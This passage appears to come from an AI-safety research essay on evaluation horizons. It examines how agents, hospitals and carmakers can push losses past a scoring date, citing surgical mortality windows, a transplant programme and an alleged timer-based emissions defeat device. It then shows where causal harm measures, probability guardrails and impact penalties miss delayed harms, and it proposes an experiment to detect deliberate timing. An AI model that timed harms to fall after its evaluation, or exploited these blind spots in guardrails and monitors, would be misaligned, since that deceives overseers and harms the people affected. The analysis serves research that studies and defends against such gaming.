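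If agents are only indifferent to losses after T, the timing of late losses will depend only on their causes. If agents search for ways to move losses past T, there will be fewer losses than expected just before T and more than expected just after it, and this pattern will move if evaluators change T.

An agent that is indifferent to what happens after T can start searching for ways to delay losses as it gains more freedom. While it chooses from a short list, it can only take the plans on that list. Once it can draw up its own plans, and delaying losses past T is one of the easy ways to raise its score, indifference to later years is enough to lead it to do so. So an evaluator who finds no surplus of losses just after T has learned how the agent behaves with its present options, and can't assume that it will behave the same way with better ones.

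### Surgical deaths and the thirtieth day

Researchers have looked for this surplus in hospital records. A common measure of surgical quality in the United States is the share of patients who die within 30 days of an operation. Like a five-year survival rate, it depends only on whether patients are alive on a set date, so a hospital could improve its figure by keeping a dying patient on life support past the thirtieth day.

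Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Changes in Survival after Cardiac Surgery Are Associated with the Thirty-Day*, studied 595,089 American hospital admissions for major heart surgery between 2005 and 2009. They calculated the risk of dying in hospital on each day after the operation and used a statistical method to detect changes in the trend, which occurred at day 6 and day 30. According to Medical Xpress (2014), 19,454 of the patients (3.27%) died. The risk of dying was about 1% from day 30 to day 31, compared with 0.63% to 0.81% on days in the week before.

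The change at day 6 occurs because patients who are recovering well go home around then, which leaves the sickest in hospital. Maxwell and colleagues found no comparable medical reason for the change at day 30. They suggested that the benchmark may influence doctors' decisions, but said that only further studies could establish the cause.

The 95% confidence interval for the later change runs from day 20 to day 35, so the change may not have happened at day 30. A month is also a natural point for doctors and families to reconsider a treatment that isn't working, even if no one is tracking deaths.

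Later studies did not find the surplus. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day*, analysed 1,725,291 surgical admissions at 158 hospitals in 2010 and 2011. They compared each hospital's death rates on days 26 to 30 with those on days 31 to 35 and found no significant increase at any hospital. They also cite a 2017 study by Hua and colleagues that found no rise immediately after day 30 among heart bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York.

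The hospital-by-hospital result is weaker than it sounds. Qiu and colleagues ran 158 tests, so they required a p-value of 0.00029 or less, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed by chance alone. Their methods section describes a rank-sum test on daily death rates, with five values from before day 30 and five from after. The smallest two-sided p-value this test can produce with two groups of five is 2/252, or about 0.008. If they ran the test this way, no hospital could have met the threshold, however many of its patients died on day 31.

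Their combined survival curve for all the hospitals is better evidence. They saw no sharp drop in it around day 30, although they judged this by eye. The sample also included every kind of surgery, which could have diluted an effect confined to heart patients. These studies don't establish that the 30-day window changed when anyone died.

The evidence that the 30-day window misses deaths is much clearer. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* covers seven kinds of cancer operation in a Japanese national database. The 30-day rate captured only 38.7% of surgery-related deaths after removal of the oesophagus and 53.3% after removal of the right side of the colon. The share reached 90% only with a window of 120 to 150 days. These figures are not evidence that surgeons postponed the deaths. Patients now live longer after complications than they did when a month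 seemed a long enough window.

A ranking of hospitals can miss half of the deaths and still keep the same order, if every hospital's figure omits the same share. *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality* (Mittel, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that hospitals' assessments stayed the same for bypass surgery in New York State. A short window rewards postponing deaths only when some hospitals have more late deaths than others.

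### A transplant programme and its one-year mark

ProPublica obtained recordings of 2019 staff meetings at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey, which give direct evidence that doctors aimed to keep a patient alive until a particular date. The patient had been in a vegetative state since his heart transplant the previous September. The director of the transplant programme said that they would "need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum".

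Federal regulators judged transplant programmes by the share of patients still alive one year after the operation. The next national report on transplant survival was due on June 30, and the director explained that if the patient died after that date, the problem would be delayed by six months. He also advised staff not to offer the family palliative care, which aims at comfort, until September, when a year would have passed since the operation.

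Of the 38 people who received hearts there in 2018, six had already died within a year, which put the survival rate at 84.2%. A seventh death would have reduced it to 81.6%. The director feared that regulators would then impose an improvement agreement, and he estimated that defending the programme under such an agreement would cost $2 million. Intensive care typically costs more than $3,000 a day, according to a study ProPublica cites. At that price, the five months from the April meeting to the anniversary would cost around $450,000. These rough figures fit the premise that delaying a loss can cost less than the penalty for it.

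This case differs from the worked examples because staying alive usually counts as a benefit. Here, the medical team believed the patient would never wake up. His sister and daughter lost the chance to decide on his behalf whether treatment should continue. A measure that records only whether a patient is alive on a given date does not count that loss.

Staff also recalled a lung transplant patient who stayed in the hospital until day 366, then left for rehabilitation and died the same day. The hospital replied that selected excerpts from long medical discussions could distort their meaning. Federal inspectors later reviewed the case of a patient whose details matched the man's and found no evidence that doctors had told his next of kin how poor his prognosis was, ProPublica reported. The hospital disputed some of the findings and said its staff had kept the family informed. The findings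 support the account of what the family didn't know, while the evidence about the motive comes from the recordings. If the recordings mean what they appear to mean, the doctors postponed the death because of the one-year mark.

### Emission controls that outlast the test

In 2016 Germany's motor transport authority accused Fiat Chrysler of doing something similar with exhaust fumes. *Fiat Chrysler denies accusations of emissions cheat device* (Tromans, 2016) reports the authority's claim that software in the diesel Fiat 500X switched off the exhaust treatment after 22 minutes. The standard approval test takes about 20. A car built that way would emit untreated exhaust for the last 38 minutes of an hour's drive, and the test would not detect it.

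The company denied the accusation, and the Italian authorities took its side. Germany then took the matter to the European Commission, writing in a letter reported by Fortune (2016) that tests on the 500X and two other models could prove "illegal use of a device to switch off exhaust treatment systems". A second German allegation followed, with a switch-off time of 90 minutes according to Autocar's *Fiat accused of defeat device use on 500X*.

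In *How They Did It*, the independent researchers Contag, Li and colleagues examined the 500X's software and identified a timer-based defeat device, a mechanism that weakens emission controls in normal driving. They say their main findings agree with the German tests. They bought their copy of the software, sold as unmodified, from a site for car-tuning enthusiasts. The length of the timer is uncertain, but both reported figures are longer than the 20-minute test. Brown, in *International Team Reveals Mechanisms of VW, Fiat Software Emissions Defeat Codes*, reports that the researchers found 26 minutes and 40 seconds, whereas the German authority had said 22 minutes.

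Cleaning the exhaust makes an engine less efficient, which would explain the motive. One common device traps nitrogen oxides, but it fills up within five minutes at most, and the engine runs less efficiently while clearing it. A manufacturer that clears the trap only during the test still gets full approval and avoids most of that loss in efficiency.

Volkswagen's device was much more elaborate. Contag and colleagues show that it compared the distance a car had covered over time with the profiles of known tests. Some later versions also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees, which doesn't happen when a car is running on rollers in a laboratory. A timer doesn't detect tests and only has to keep the controls on for longer than a test normally lasts. Making the test longer by a random amount could therefore expose a timer, but software that recognises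 the test could keep the controls on until the test ended.

If the allegation against Fiat Chrysler is correct, the exhaust treatment was timed to stop shortly after 20 minutes because of the length of the test. That timing is hard to explain on engineering grounds. The company maintains its denial despite the German tests and the software analysis, so the claim about intent remains an allegation.

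### Good grades now, worse grades later

Teaching can produce the same pattern without any device. Scott Carrell and James West tested this in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), using records from the United States Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to instructors in compulsory introductory courses, then requires them to take follow-on courses in the same subjects. Everyone in a course sits the same exam, so an instructor can't raise grades just by marking generously.

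Instructors whose students did unusually well in the introductory course received better student evaluations, but those students tended to do worse in the later courses. Since students were assigned to instructors at random, the later difference is probably due to the teaching rather than the kind of student each instructor attracted.

An instructor of this kind, like the 15-and-60 plan, produces an early gain and a later loss. But the study doesn't show that any instructor was aiming for end-of-term results. Some may teach closely to the exam because of how the academy judges them, and others may just believe in teaching that way. The end-of-term measure certainly doesn't capture the later loss, but whether it also helps cause that loss is an open question. In either case, a university that promoted staff on current grades or student evaluations would favour these instructors.

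### Infections after the model ends

Governments use epidemic models to choose between policies, so the problem can arise before any policy takes effect. Silva, Del Valle and Plank (2025), in *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy*, discuss models that compare closing schools with keeping them open over a fixed period. Closing schools slows the spread of infection, so the model shows fewer cases in that period. But some of the cases that appear to be prevented may only be delayed until after the period ends, when schools have reopened, in which case the model overstates the benefit of closing them.

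Ending an epidemic model too early can greatly overstate how many infections a school closure prevents. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people with open schools, 600 catch the disease by week 20 and the epidemic is then over. With closed schools, 250 catch it by week 20 and another 300 catch it after the schools reopen. A model that stops at week 20 would count 350 infections as prevented, although the closure prevented only 50 and delayed the other 300.

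The short period also leaves out harm from disrupted education, which Silva and colleagues point out may take years to appear. The comparison at week 20 therefore favours closing the schools in two ways. It counts people whose infections were only delayed as having avoided infection, and it omits much of what the children lose.

If a vaccine arrives in week 25, many of the 300 later infections will never happen. If hospitals are close to full, spreading the cases out saves lives. Silva and colleagues therefore want modellers to consider what a government is trying to achieve. They also suggest running the model for longer, testing how the result changes with the end date, and modelling what happens once the measure ends.

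They also suggest reporting how many people are still susceptible at the end of the period. In the example, 400 people have not been infected by week 20 if the schools stay open, and 750 if they close. From that number, the government can see the risk of a second wave without a forecast of when it will come. This is a practical example of using the state of the world at T to show what may follow.

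In this account, infections move past the end date because of how epidemics work, not because anyone is gaming the measure, and the model's total leaves them out. The selection problem appears once a government ranks policies by their totals at week 20, because a policy that delays 350 infections past that date then looks as good as one that prevents them.

### Evidence from AI systems

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to show an AI system deliberately timing a harm to fall after its evaluation ends. The camera tampering in the MONA grid game interferes with the measurement and doesn't depend on a date. The hopping robot did time its leap, but it harmed nobody. Nothing in the families' reports about chatbots suggests that any system delayed the harm.

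An experiment could test directly for deliberate timing. Researchers would give copies of an agent a task in which a loss is due in year 5. Each copy could delay the loss by any number of years using few resources, or prevent it using more. Researchers would tell one group of copies that scoring stops at year 5, tell a second group that it stops at year 10, and tell a third group nothing. If the first group moved the loss to year 6 and the second moved it to year 11, they would be timing it to fall just after the horizon.

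The option to pay for a delay is essential to the design. Without it, researchers might find only that an agent accepts the 15-and-60 plan at T = 5 and rejects it at T = 6. An agent could produce this result just by ranking ready-made plans by their score, without trying to move a loss.

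## How causal definitions of harm set the date of comparison

The leading causal definitions of harm contain no symbol for the evaluation horizon, T. The variable that records the outcome sets the date of comparison, so a designer who chooses that variable when scoring an agent also chooses T, possibly without noticing.

### The same patient under another treatment

A structural causal model consists of variables and functions. Each function calculates one variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects the variable, such as a patient's genes. To work out a counterfactual, a modeller infers the likely noise values from what happened, replaces the action with the alternative, and runs the functions again with the noise unchanged. The result describes the same patient under a different treatment. Trial averages alone can't provide this, because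 nobody observes one patient under both treatments.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens and colleagues define harm with such a model. An agent takes action a in context x, and the outcome is y. The default action is ā, and y* is an outcome that might have followed from it. With U for the person's utility, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ over y* of P(y* under ā, given a, x and y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

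This is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counting only the possibilities in which they would have been better off. The agent then maximises a harm-penalised utility:

V = U − λh

The number λ measures the agent's aversion to harm. At λ = 0 the agent maximises ordinary expected utility, so one unit of benefit cancels one unit of harm. At λ = 10 it needs 11 units of expected benefit to make up for one unit of expected harm.

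The main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% alive, so an agent that considers only survival is indifferent between them.

If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would also have died untreated. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Its expected benefit is also larger, at 0.4 against 0.3, so the two survival rates are equal. The harm-penalised utility is 0.8 for Treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for Treatment 2. Treatment 1 therefore scores higher for any positive λ. Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer it too.

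### Choosing the outcome variable

The example specifies whether patients die, but not when. Adding dates changes the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that the disease kills 10% of untreated patients in the first month and another 40% by the end of year 5. Treatment 1 works as before. Treatment 2 keeps everyone alive through the first month, but it slowly damages the liver in 20% of patients and kills them in year 3.

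| Outcome recorded in Y | Alive if untreated | Alive after Treatment 1 | Alive after Treatment 2 | Harm of Treatment 1 | Harm of Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival at one month | 90% | 96% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Survival at five years | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.1 |

Both rows use the same definition, default and patients, but which treatment scores higher depends on when survival is measured. Treatment 2 scores higher if Y is survival at one month, by 1.00 to 0.96 at every value of λ, while Treatment 1 scores higher at every positive λ if Y is survival at five years.

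The theorems in the paper take Y as given, so they don't protect against a bad choice of Y. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that an agent maximising V with a positive λ never takes such an action. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on what actually happens will favour a strictly harmful action after some change in the environment. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful at five years but not at one month, so an agent using the one-month score can prescribe it without contradicting the first theorem.

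The same goes for the upper bound they use in place of the true harm when nobody knows the full causal model. For survival, the bound on expected harm is the smaller of the share of patients who would survive untreated and the share who die under treatment. At five years the bound is 0.2 for both treatments, which is cautious but doesn't distinguish between them. At one month it is 0.04 for Treatment 1 and 0 for Treatment 2, so Treatment 2 looks less harmful even though it goes on to kill a fifth of its patients.

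Y can also describe a whole course of events instead of one date. If U adds up the person's utility in each year to T, the definition gives the running total, averaged over the possible alternatives, and gains in some years still offset losses in others. A designer who wanted the shortfall sum would have to apply the definition to each year separately and add the results.

A forecast can extend the horizon past the date of measurement. In one of their illustrations, Y is a brain scan of a patient with multiple sclerosis, and U is the number of quality-adjusted life years that a model predicts from the scan. The harm done by the disease is the difference between that prediction and the one for a generated image of the same brain without the disease. The horizon is the period the prediction covers, and h omits any late harm that the model fails to predict.

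Their main experiment concerns the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Using data from randomised trials, they compared each dose with no dose at all. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day, and a slightly reduced dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment effect. Here Y is the reduction in symptom severity. It doesn't include side effects that appear years later, so no value of λ would lower the dose because of them.

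### Harm one step at a time

Treatment is usually a series of decisions. In an appendix, Richens and colleagues extend their definition to reinforcement learning, with the example of an agent that chooses treatments for major depression. The default is whatever the standard treatment rules prescribe for a patient in the same state. They modify the Bellman equation, which gives the value of an action as the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of what follows:

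Q(a, s) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | a, s) × [R(a, s, s′) − λh(a, s, s′) + γ × (value of continuing from s′)]

h(a, s, s′) = Σ over s* of P(s* under ā(s), given a, s and s′) × max{0, R(ā(s), s, s*) − R(a, s, s′)}

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, s* is a state that might have followed the default action ā(s), and R is the reward for the step. Both rewards inside the "max" belong to the same step, and both actions start from the same state.

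The following derivation applies the paper's two equations to the 15-and-60 plan, assuming that nothing can prevent the loss once the agent has adopted the plan. The derivation itself is not in the paper.

| Step | Reward from the agent's action | Reward from the default action in the same state | Harm h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to n − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n | −60 | −60 | 0 |

At step 0 the plan beats the default by 15, so there is no harm. At step n the person loses 60, but the default action from that state also loses 60, because the damage is already done. The harm is therefore 0 at every step, and the plan's value, 15 − 60γⁿ, doesn't depend on λ.

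The loss still counts as ordinary discounted reward. With γ = 0.9 and n = 6, the plan is worth about −16.9, so the agent rejects it, as it would even at λ = 0. At n = 20, the plan is worth about +7.7, so the agent accepts it, no matter how averse to harm its designers tried to make it.

Raising λ can even make the agent do more damage. Suppose it has to do a job in one of two ways. One causes someone a loss of 60 immediately. The other causes them no loss now but a loss of 700 at the next step, which nothing can prevent by then. Doing nothing would cause them no loss, and γ is 0.9.

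| | Value of losing 60 now | Value of losing 700 at the next step | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | −60 | −630 | Lose 60 now |
| λ = 10 | −660 | −630 | Lose 700 later |

With λ = 10, the penalty multiplies the immediate loss by 11 and does not change the delayed loss. The agent therefore has a reason to look for ways to delay losses, and it will accept a much larger loss if that loss is delayed. Richens and colleagues write that an agent trained on their equation will avoid actions whose ratio of harm to benefit is too high, but this is true only of harm that appears in the same step as the action that causes it.

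The equation does register a delayed loss if the default action could still prevent it in the step when it occurs. If the standard rule is to give an antidote on the day a reaction strikes, an agent that withholds it causes harm on that day. But if the antidote works only when given a day earlier, h is 0 on both days, because the patient feels equally well with or without it on the first day, and by the second it is too late to prevent the reaction. Impact penalties that restart their baseline at every step have the same fault.

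### Comparing long-run values

A natural repair is to compare everything that follows from the two actions. Let W(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s onward if the agent follows the default policy from then on. Each side of the comparison then includes it:

long-run h = Σ over s* of P(s* under ā(s), given a, s and s′) × max{0, [R(ā(s), s, s*) + γW(s*)] − [R(a, s, s′) + γW(s′)]}

For the 15-and-60 plan without discounting, the default side at step 0 is 0 and the plan's side is 15 − 60, so the harm is 45, the same as the running total at T = 6. At later steps both sides contain the same loss, so the harm is 0 and the agent incurs the penalty only once, when it commits to the plan. In the job example, the loss of 700 has a long-run harm of 630. At λ = 10 its value falls to −6,930, and the agent chooses to lose 60 instead. With discounting, the measure can still miss a loss that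 is far enough away, because W shrinks the loss before the comparison.

The repair requires a default for every state the agent might bring about, including states the default policy would never reach. For example, standard treatment rules may not cover a patient who has taken an experimental drug. The repair also requires W to be accurate over the whole horizon, because a search through many plans favours those whose losses W misses.

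A subtler difficulty is that W averages over patients before the "max" applies, so the patients a drug saves can cancel out those it kills. In the invented five-year example, suppose nobody can tell in advance which patients Treatment 2 will kill. Just after treatment, every patient has an 80% chance of being alive at year 5, against 50% without treatment, so the long-run harm is max{0, 0.5 − 0.8} = 0. When some of the patients die in year 3, the default can no longer save them, so the harm is 0 again. The original definition gave a harm of 0.1.

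To recover the 0.1, the model has to simulate both of each patient's entire futures with the same noise values, which amounts to using the original definition with the whole future as Y. Richens and colleagues note that this is possible in a simulation, where the noise values are available. For real patients, researchers have to learn an approximate causal model, and Richens and colleagues cite early work that does this for medical images. Predicting a patient's next scan is still far from predicting the next ten years under a treatment the patient never had.

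### One variable for every outcome

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, d, the level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. Their models have a single outcome variable, O. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The utility of the actual outcome is below d.
2. There is an alternative act and a better outcome such that doing the act, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than the better one.

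The phrase "rather than" makes the causation contrastive. The test for it is to switch to the alternative act while holding chosen facts fixed, as in the example of Batman and the cannonball.

One of their examples is an autonomous car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. The passenger's utility is 1 if unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the stationary car. Without the swerve, he would have hit the stationary car. But if they hold fixed that he didn't hit it, not swerving leaves him unhurt, so with d = 1 the swerve harmed him. They reserve "strict harm" for cases where the alternative would really have been at least as good. The swerve wasn't a strict harm, so the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

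In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern turn this into an amount:

harm = max{0, min(d, utility of the better outcome) − utility of the actual outcome}

They measure harm as the largest value over all the alternatives that satisfy the causal condition. This gives 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2, where Richens and colleagues get 0 and 10%. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients, and four fifths of them would have survived under Treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including those who would have died without treatment. They object to Richens and colleagues' approach because, with no treatment as the default action, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody.

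Their definition is just as sensitive to the date of comparison. In the invented figures, 4% of patients die within a month of Treatment 1, and all of them would have been alive at that point under Treatment 2.

| Outcome recorded | Definition | Harm of Treatment 1 | Harm of Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival at one month | Richens and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Survival at one month | Beckers and colleagues | 0.04 | 0 |
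| Survival at five years | Richens and colleagues | 0 | 0.1 |
| Survival at five years | Beckers and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.2 |

At one month, Treatment 1 is the more harmful of the two on this definition. By five years the order has reversed.

They deliberately put everything into O. They allow interventions only on complete outcomes because they don't want to examine how one part of an outcome affects another. As a result, O covers whatever period the modeller chooses, and the modeller has to summarise all of it in one number. If utility is a simple sum and d = 0, the harm of the 15-and-60 plan is the running total again, and the early gain offsets part of the late loss because both belong to one outcome. A modeller can avoid this offsetting only by giving bad years extra weight in the utility function.

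Packing has an advantage over the step-by-step equation because the definition can trace a late loss back to an early act, as long as O extends far enough. In a case that Beckers and colleagues take from the literature, Barney can take pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday. Both pills together would cure him, pill A alone cures him partly, and without pill A nothing helps. He takes only pill A. They conclude that taking it didn't harm him, since he would otherwise have had no cure. On the same definition, with a full cure as the default, skipping pill B on Tuesday did harm him. Both verdicts, one for each day's choice, use a single outcome recorded at the end.

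They also point out that defining harm in terms of utility raises older debates about utility, such as which discount factor to apply to future generations. They don't develop the point, but whoever sets the discount factor also affects how much harm is measured. If the utility function discounts later years at γ = 0.9, the harm of the 15-and-60 plan at T = 6 falls from 45 to 16.9, although the plan and the person are unchanged.

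### Defaults that drift and risks that add up

The default utility has its own date. Beckers and colleagues consider a patient who can take a medication that keeps them stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that either cures them completely or, with a small probability, kills them. Suppose the probability of death is 0.1. If the default is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1. But if the patient has taken the medication for some time and got used to it, Beckers and colleagues think 0.5 is a reasonable default. With that default, the medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.05.

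They use this to explain why someone with a tolerable life might reasonably refuse a risky operation. It also allows an agent to lower its harm score by waiting. If the agent prescribes the medication and its designers assess it a year later against the new default, the harm of 0.5 disappears, although the patient is no better off. Unlike postponement, this lowers the standard of comparison without moving the loss. Fixing d at the time of the first decision would prevent this.

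The length of time a comparison covers also matters when the harm is a small risk. Following work in decision theory, Beckers and colleagues let a designer adjust probabilities to match how people treat them. In their example, a car driven at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident on each trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. Because people treat such risks as zero, Beckers and colleagues set the adjusted probability to zero, and the faster car comes out less harmful.

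This works for a single trip. Over 50,000 trips, roughly two a day for a lifetime, the chance of a fatal accident is about 5% at the speed limit and 2.5% at the lower speed. Few people would round 5% down to zero, so the risk counts if O covers a lifetime of driving, even though it is rounded to zero when O covers one trip. A manufacturer could therefore determine the verdict by choosing how much driving O covers.

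### Guardrails that bound the probability of harm

Some safety proposals estimate the probability of a harmful event, rather than the amount of harm, and block any action that makes the event too likely. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee always acts on the highest estimate of risk, it can't underestimate the true risk.

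Theories differ in plausibility, so the method multiplies each theory's predicted probability of harm by its plausibility given the data, then adopts the prediction of the theory with the highest product. With enough independent observations, this prediction is provably at least as high as the true probability of harm, provided that the true theory is among those considered.

Harm here is a yes-or-no variable, H, and its probability can depend on the theory, the context and the data in any way the designer likes. The framework therefore sets no time limit, but its illustration looks only one step ahead, because it computes the probability of harm from the next state alone. A guardrail built this way would approve the 15-and-60 plan at step 0, because the next state is good. Just before step n, it would reject every available action, because all of them lead to the loss.

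Designers could avoid this by classifying a state as harmful once a later loss has become unavoidable, but then they would need a way to recognise such states. Dropping the time limit doesn't work for every event. If H is "the patient dies", with no date, its probability is 1 whatever the agent does, and the guardrail blocks every action.

A more recent paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a system trained to estimate how likely statements are, without being rewarded for the effects of its answers. Before releasing a prediction, a guardrail uses the same system to estimate the log-odds of H if the prediction is released and if it is withheld. (The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The guardrail withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds by at least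 a set threshold, α.

The designers choose H, which can be any yes-or-no statement in ordinary language. It has a time limit only if they write one in. One of the paper's examples, which has no date, is that the system has reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down.

A guardrail can release a dangerous prediction if the time limit is either short or very long. Suppose, with invented figures, that H has a 1% chance of happening each year if the guardrail withholds the prediction. Releasing it adds a one-time extra 10% chance of H, in either year 1 or year 6. H counts if it happens by the end of year T. The table shows how much releasing the prediction increases the log-odds of H.

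| When the extra risk falls | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 6 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2.49 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.16 |
| Year 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.16 |

With α = 1, the guardrail lets through the prediction whose danger falls in year 6 if the limit is five years, and both predictions if the limit is a hundred years. Over a hundred years, H has a 63% chance of happening anyway, so the extra risk barely changes the odds. A very long limit therefore hides the early danger too, much as a very late snapshot misses a killing. With a lower α, the guardrail would catch both predictions at T = 100, but it would also withhold many harmless ones at shorter horizons.

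Small risks can accumulate over many releases. Suppose that α is 0.1 and 100 predictions each raise the log-odds of H by 0.09. Every release passes the test, but if the increases add, the odds of H grow about 8,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. When the deployment has a bounded horizon, they suggest dividing a total budget among the releases. But this horizon limits only how long the system keeps answering, and its last answer could still cause harm years later.

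Their main safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors should be very rare and that training gives no signal favouring them. In their example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, the predictor would have to make the same kind of mistake about 10,000 times.

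That argument covers harm that the guardrail should have predicted. If H is limited to the next five years and the chatbot's users fall ill in year 6, the predictor can correctly report 10,000 times that the next reply won't cause H.

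## Impact penalties and delayed side effects

To use a causal measure of harm, a designer must be able to name the outcome that matters, such as survival or the event H. But a robot in a house or factory could break, spill or block thousands of things, and nobody can list them all. Some designers therefore penalise the agent for changing the world, including in ways they did not foresee. An impact penalty reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent moves the world from a baseline. The formula rarely contains a horizon T, so how long an effect counts depends on where the baseline starts and how far ahead the designer simulates.

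### Charging for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain what such a penalty should do with two examples. A robot crossing a room by the shortest route would knock over a vase, which it could easily walk around. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but also rule out the omelette. They instead give the agent, at every step,

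task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures the deviation from the baseline and β sets its weight. A suitable β makes the penalty large enough to stop the agent from breaking the vase to save a few seconds, but small enough that it will still use eggs to make the omelette.

Their own choice of d, relative reachability, measures what the agent can no longer bring about. The reachability of state s from state x is

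R(x; s) = the highest expected value of γᵣ^N that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to s, and γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability. R is 1 if the agent is already in s and 0 if it can never get there. With γᵣ = 1, only the chance of ever arriving matters. The deviation is then

d = average over all states s of max{0, R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s)}

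Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so d rises. As in the shortfall sum, the "max" excludes gains.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward of type i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

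penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

which they divide by a scaling term before weighting it. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers really wanted. The absolute value means that the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues want this because an agent that avoids being switched off gains the ability to pursue almost anything.

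### Where the baseline starts

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent was switched on. It works badly wherever the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, and the agent's task is to walk to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which they call interference.

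Comparing the world with what would have happened without the agent's actions avoids the problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as a common baseline in work on side effects. It comes in two versions. The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is reset at each step to what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on.

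The stepwise baseline starts afresh at each step to prevent a behaviour called offsetting. Suppose a vase on a moving belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent receives a reward of 50 for taking it off. Under the initial inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase is a deviation. If the penalty is 1 for each step of deviation, and 15 steps remain after the vase would have broken, leaving it safely on the floor incurs a penalty of 15. The agent does better by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for the rescue at most once, when it lifts the vase off, and gains nothing by destroying it afterwards.

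### A vase that breaks later

The stepwise baseline has trouble with the reverse case, in which the agent puts a safe vase on the belt. Suppose the agent does this at step 0 and then does nothing, and the vase breaks at step 3.

| Step | Actual state | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On the belt, intact | On the floor, intact | On the floor, intact |
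| 1 | On the belt, intact | On the floor, intact | On the belt, intact |
| 2 | On the belt, intact | On the floor, intact | On the belt, intact |
| 3 | Broken | On the floor, intact | Broken |

The initial baseline registers the breakage at step 3, but the stepwise baseline doesn't, because by then the vase would break even if the agent did nothing. The stepwise baseline registers a difference only at step 0, when the vase is on the belt instead of the floor. The one-step harm equation misses late harms in the same way, because it restarts its comparison at every step.

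However, the two methods miss different losses. Relative reachability measures what the agent could still do, so if nobody can retrieve the vase once it is on the belt, states with an intact vase become unreachable at step 0 and the agent is penalised immediately. The breakage escapes the penalty only if the agent could have lifted the vase off again. In that case, with γᵣ = 1, putting it on the belt incurs no penalty, because the agent can undo it. The agent loses that chance later, at a step when it does nothing, and doing nothing is never penalised. The one-step harm equation, by contrast, misses the losses that have become unavoidable.

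### Inaction rollouts

To catch such effects, designers simulate what each action sets in motion. An inaction rollout is a simulation of the future in which the agent takes no further action. The calculation for one action goes as follows:

1. Make two copies of the present state in a model of the world. In one the agent takes the action, and in the other it does nothing.
2. Run both copies forward, with the agent doing nothing from then on.
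3. Compare the two copies at the same later date or dates, and charge the agent now for the difference.

In the first copy, the vase is on the belt and breaks at step 3, while in the second it stays on the floor. Comparing the copies at step 3 or later reveals the damage, so the agent receives the penalty at step 0, when it puts the vase on the belt.

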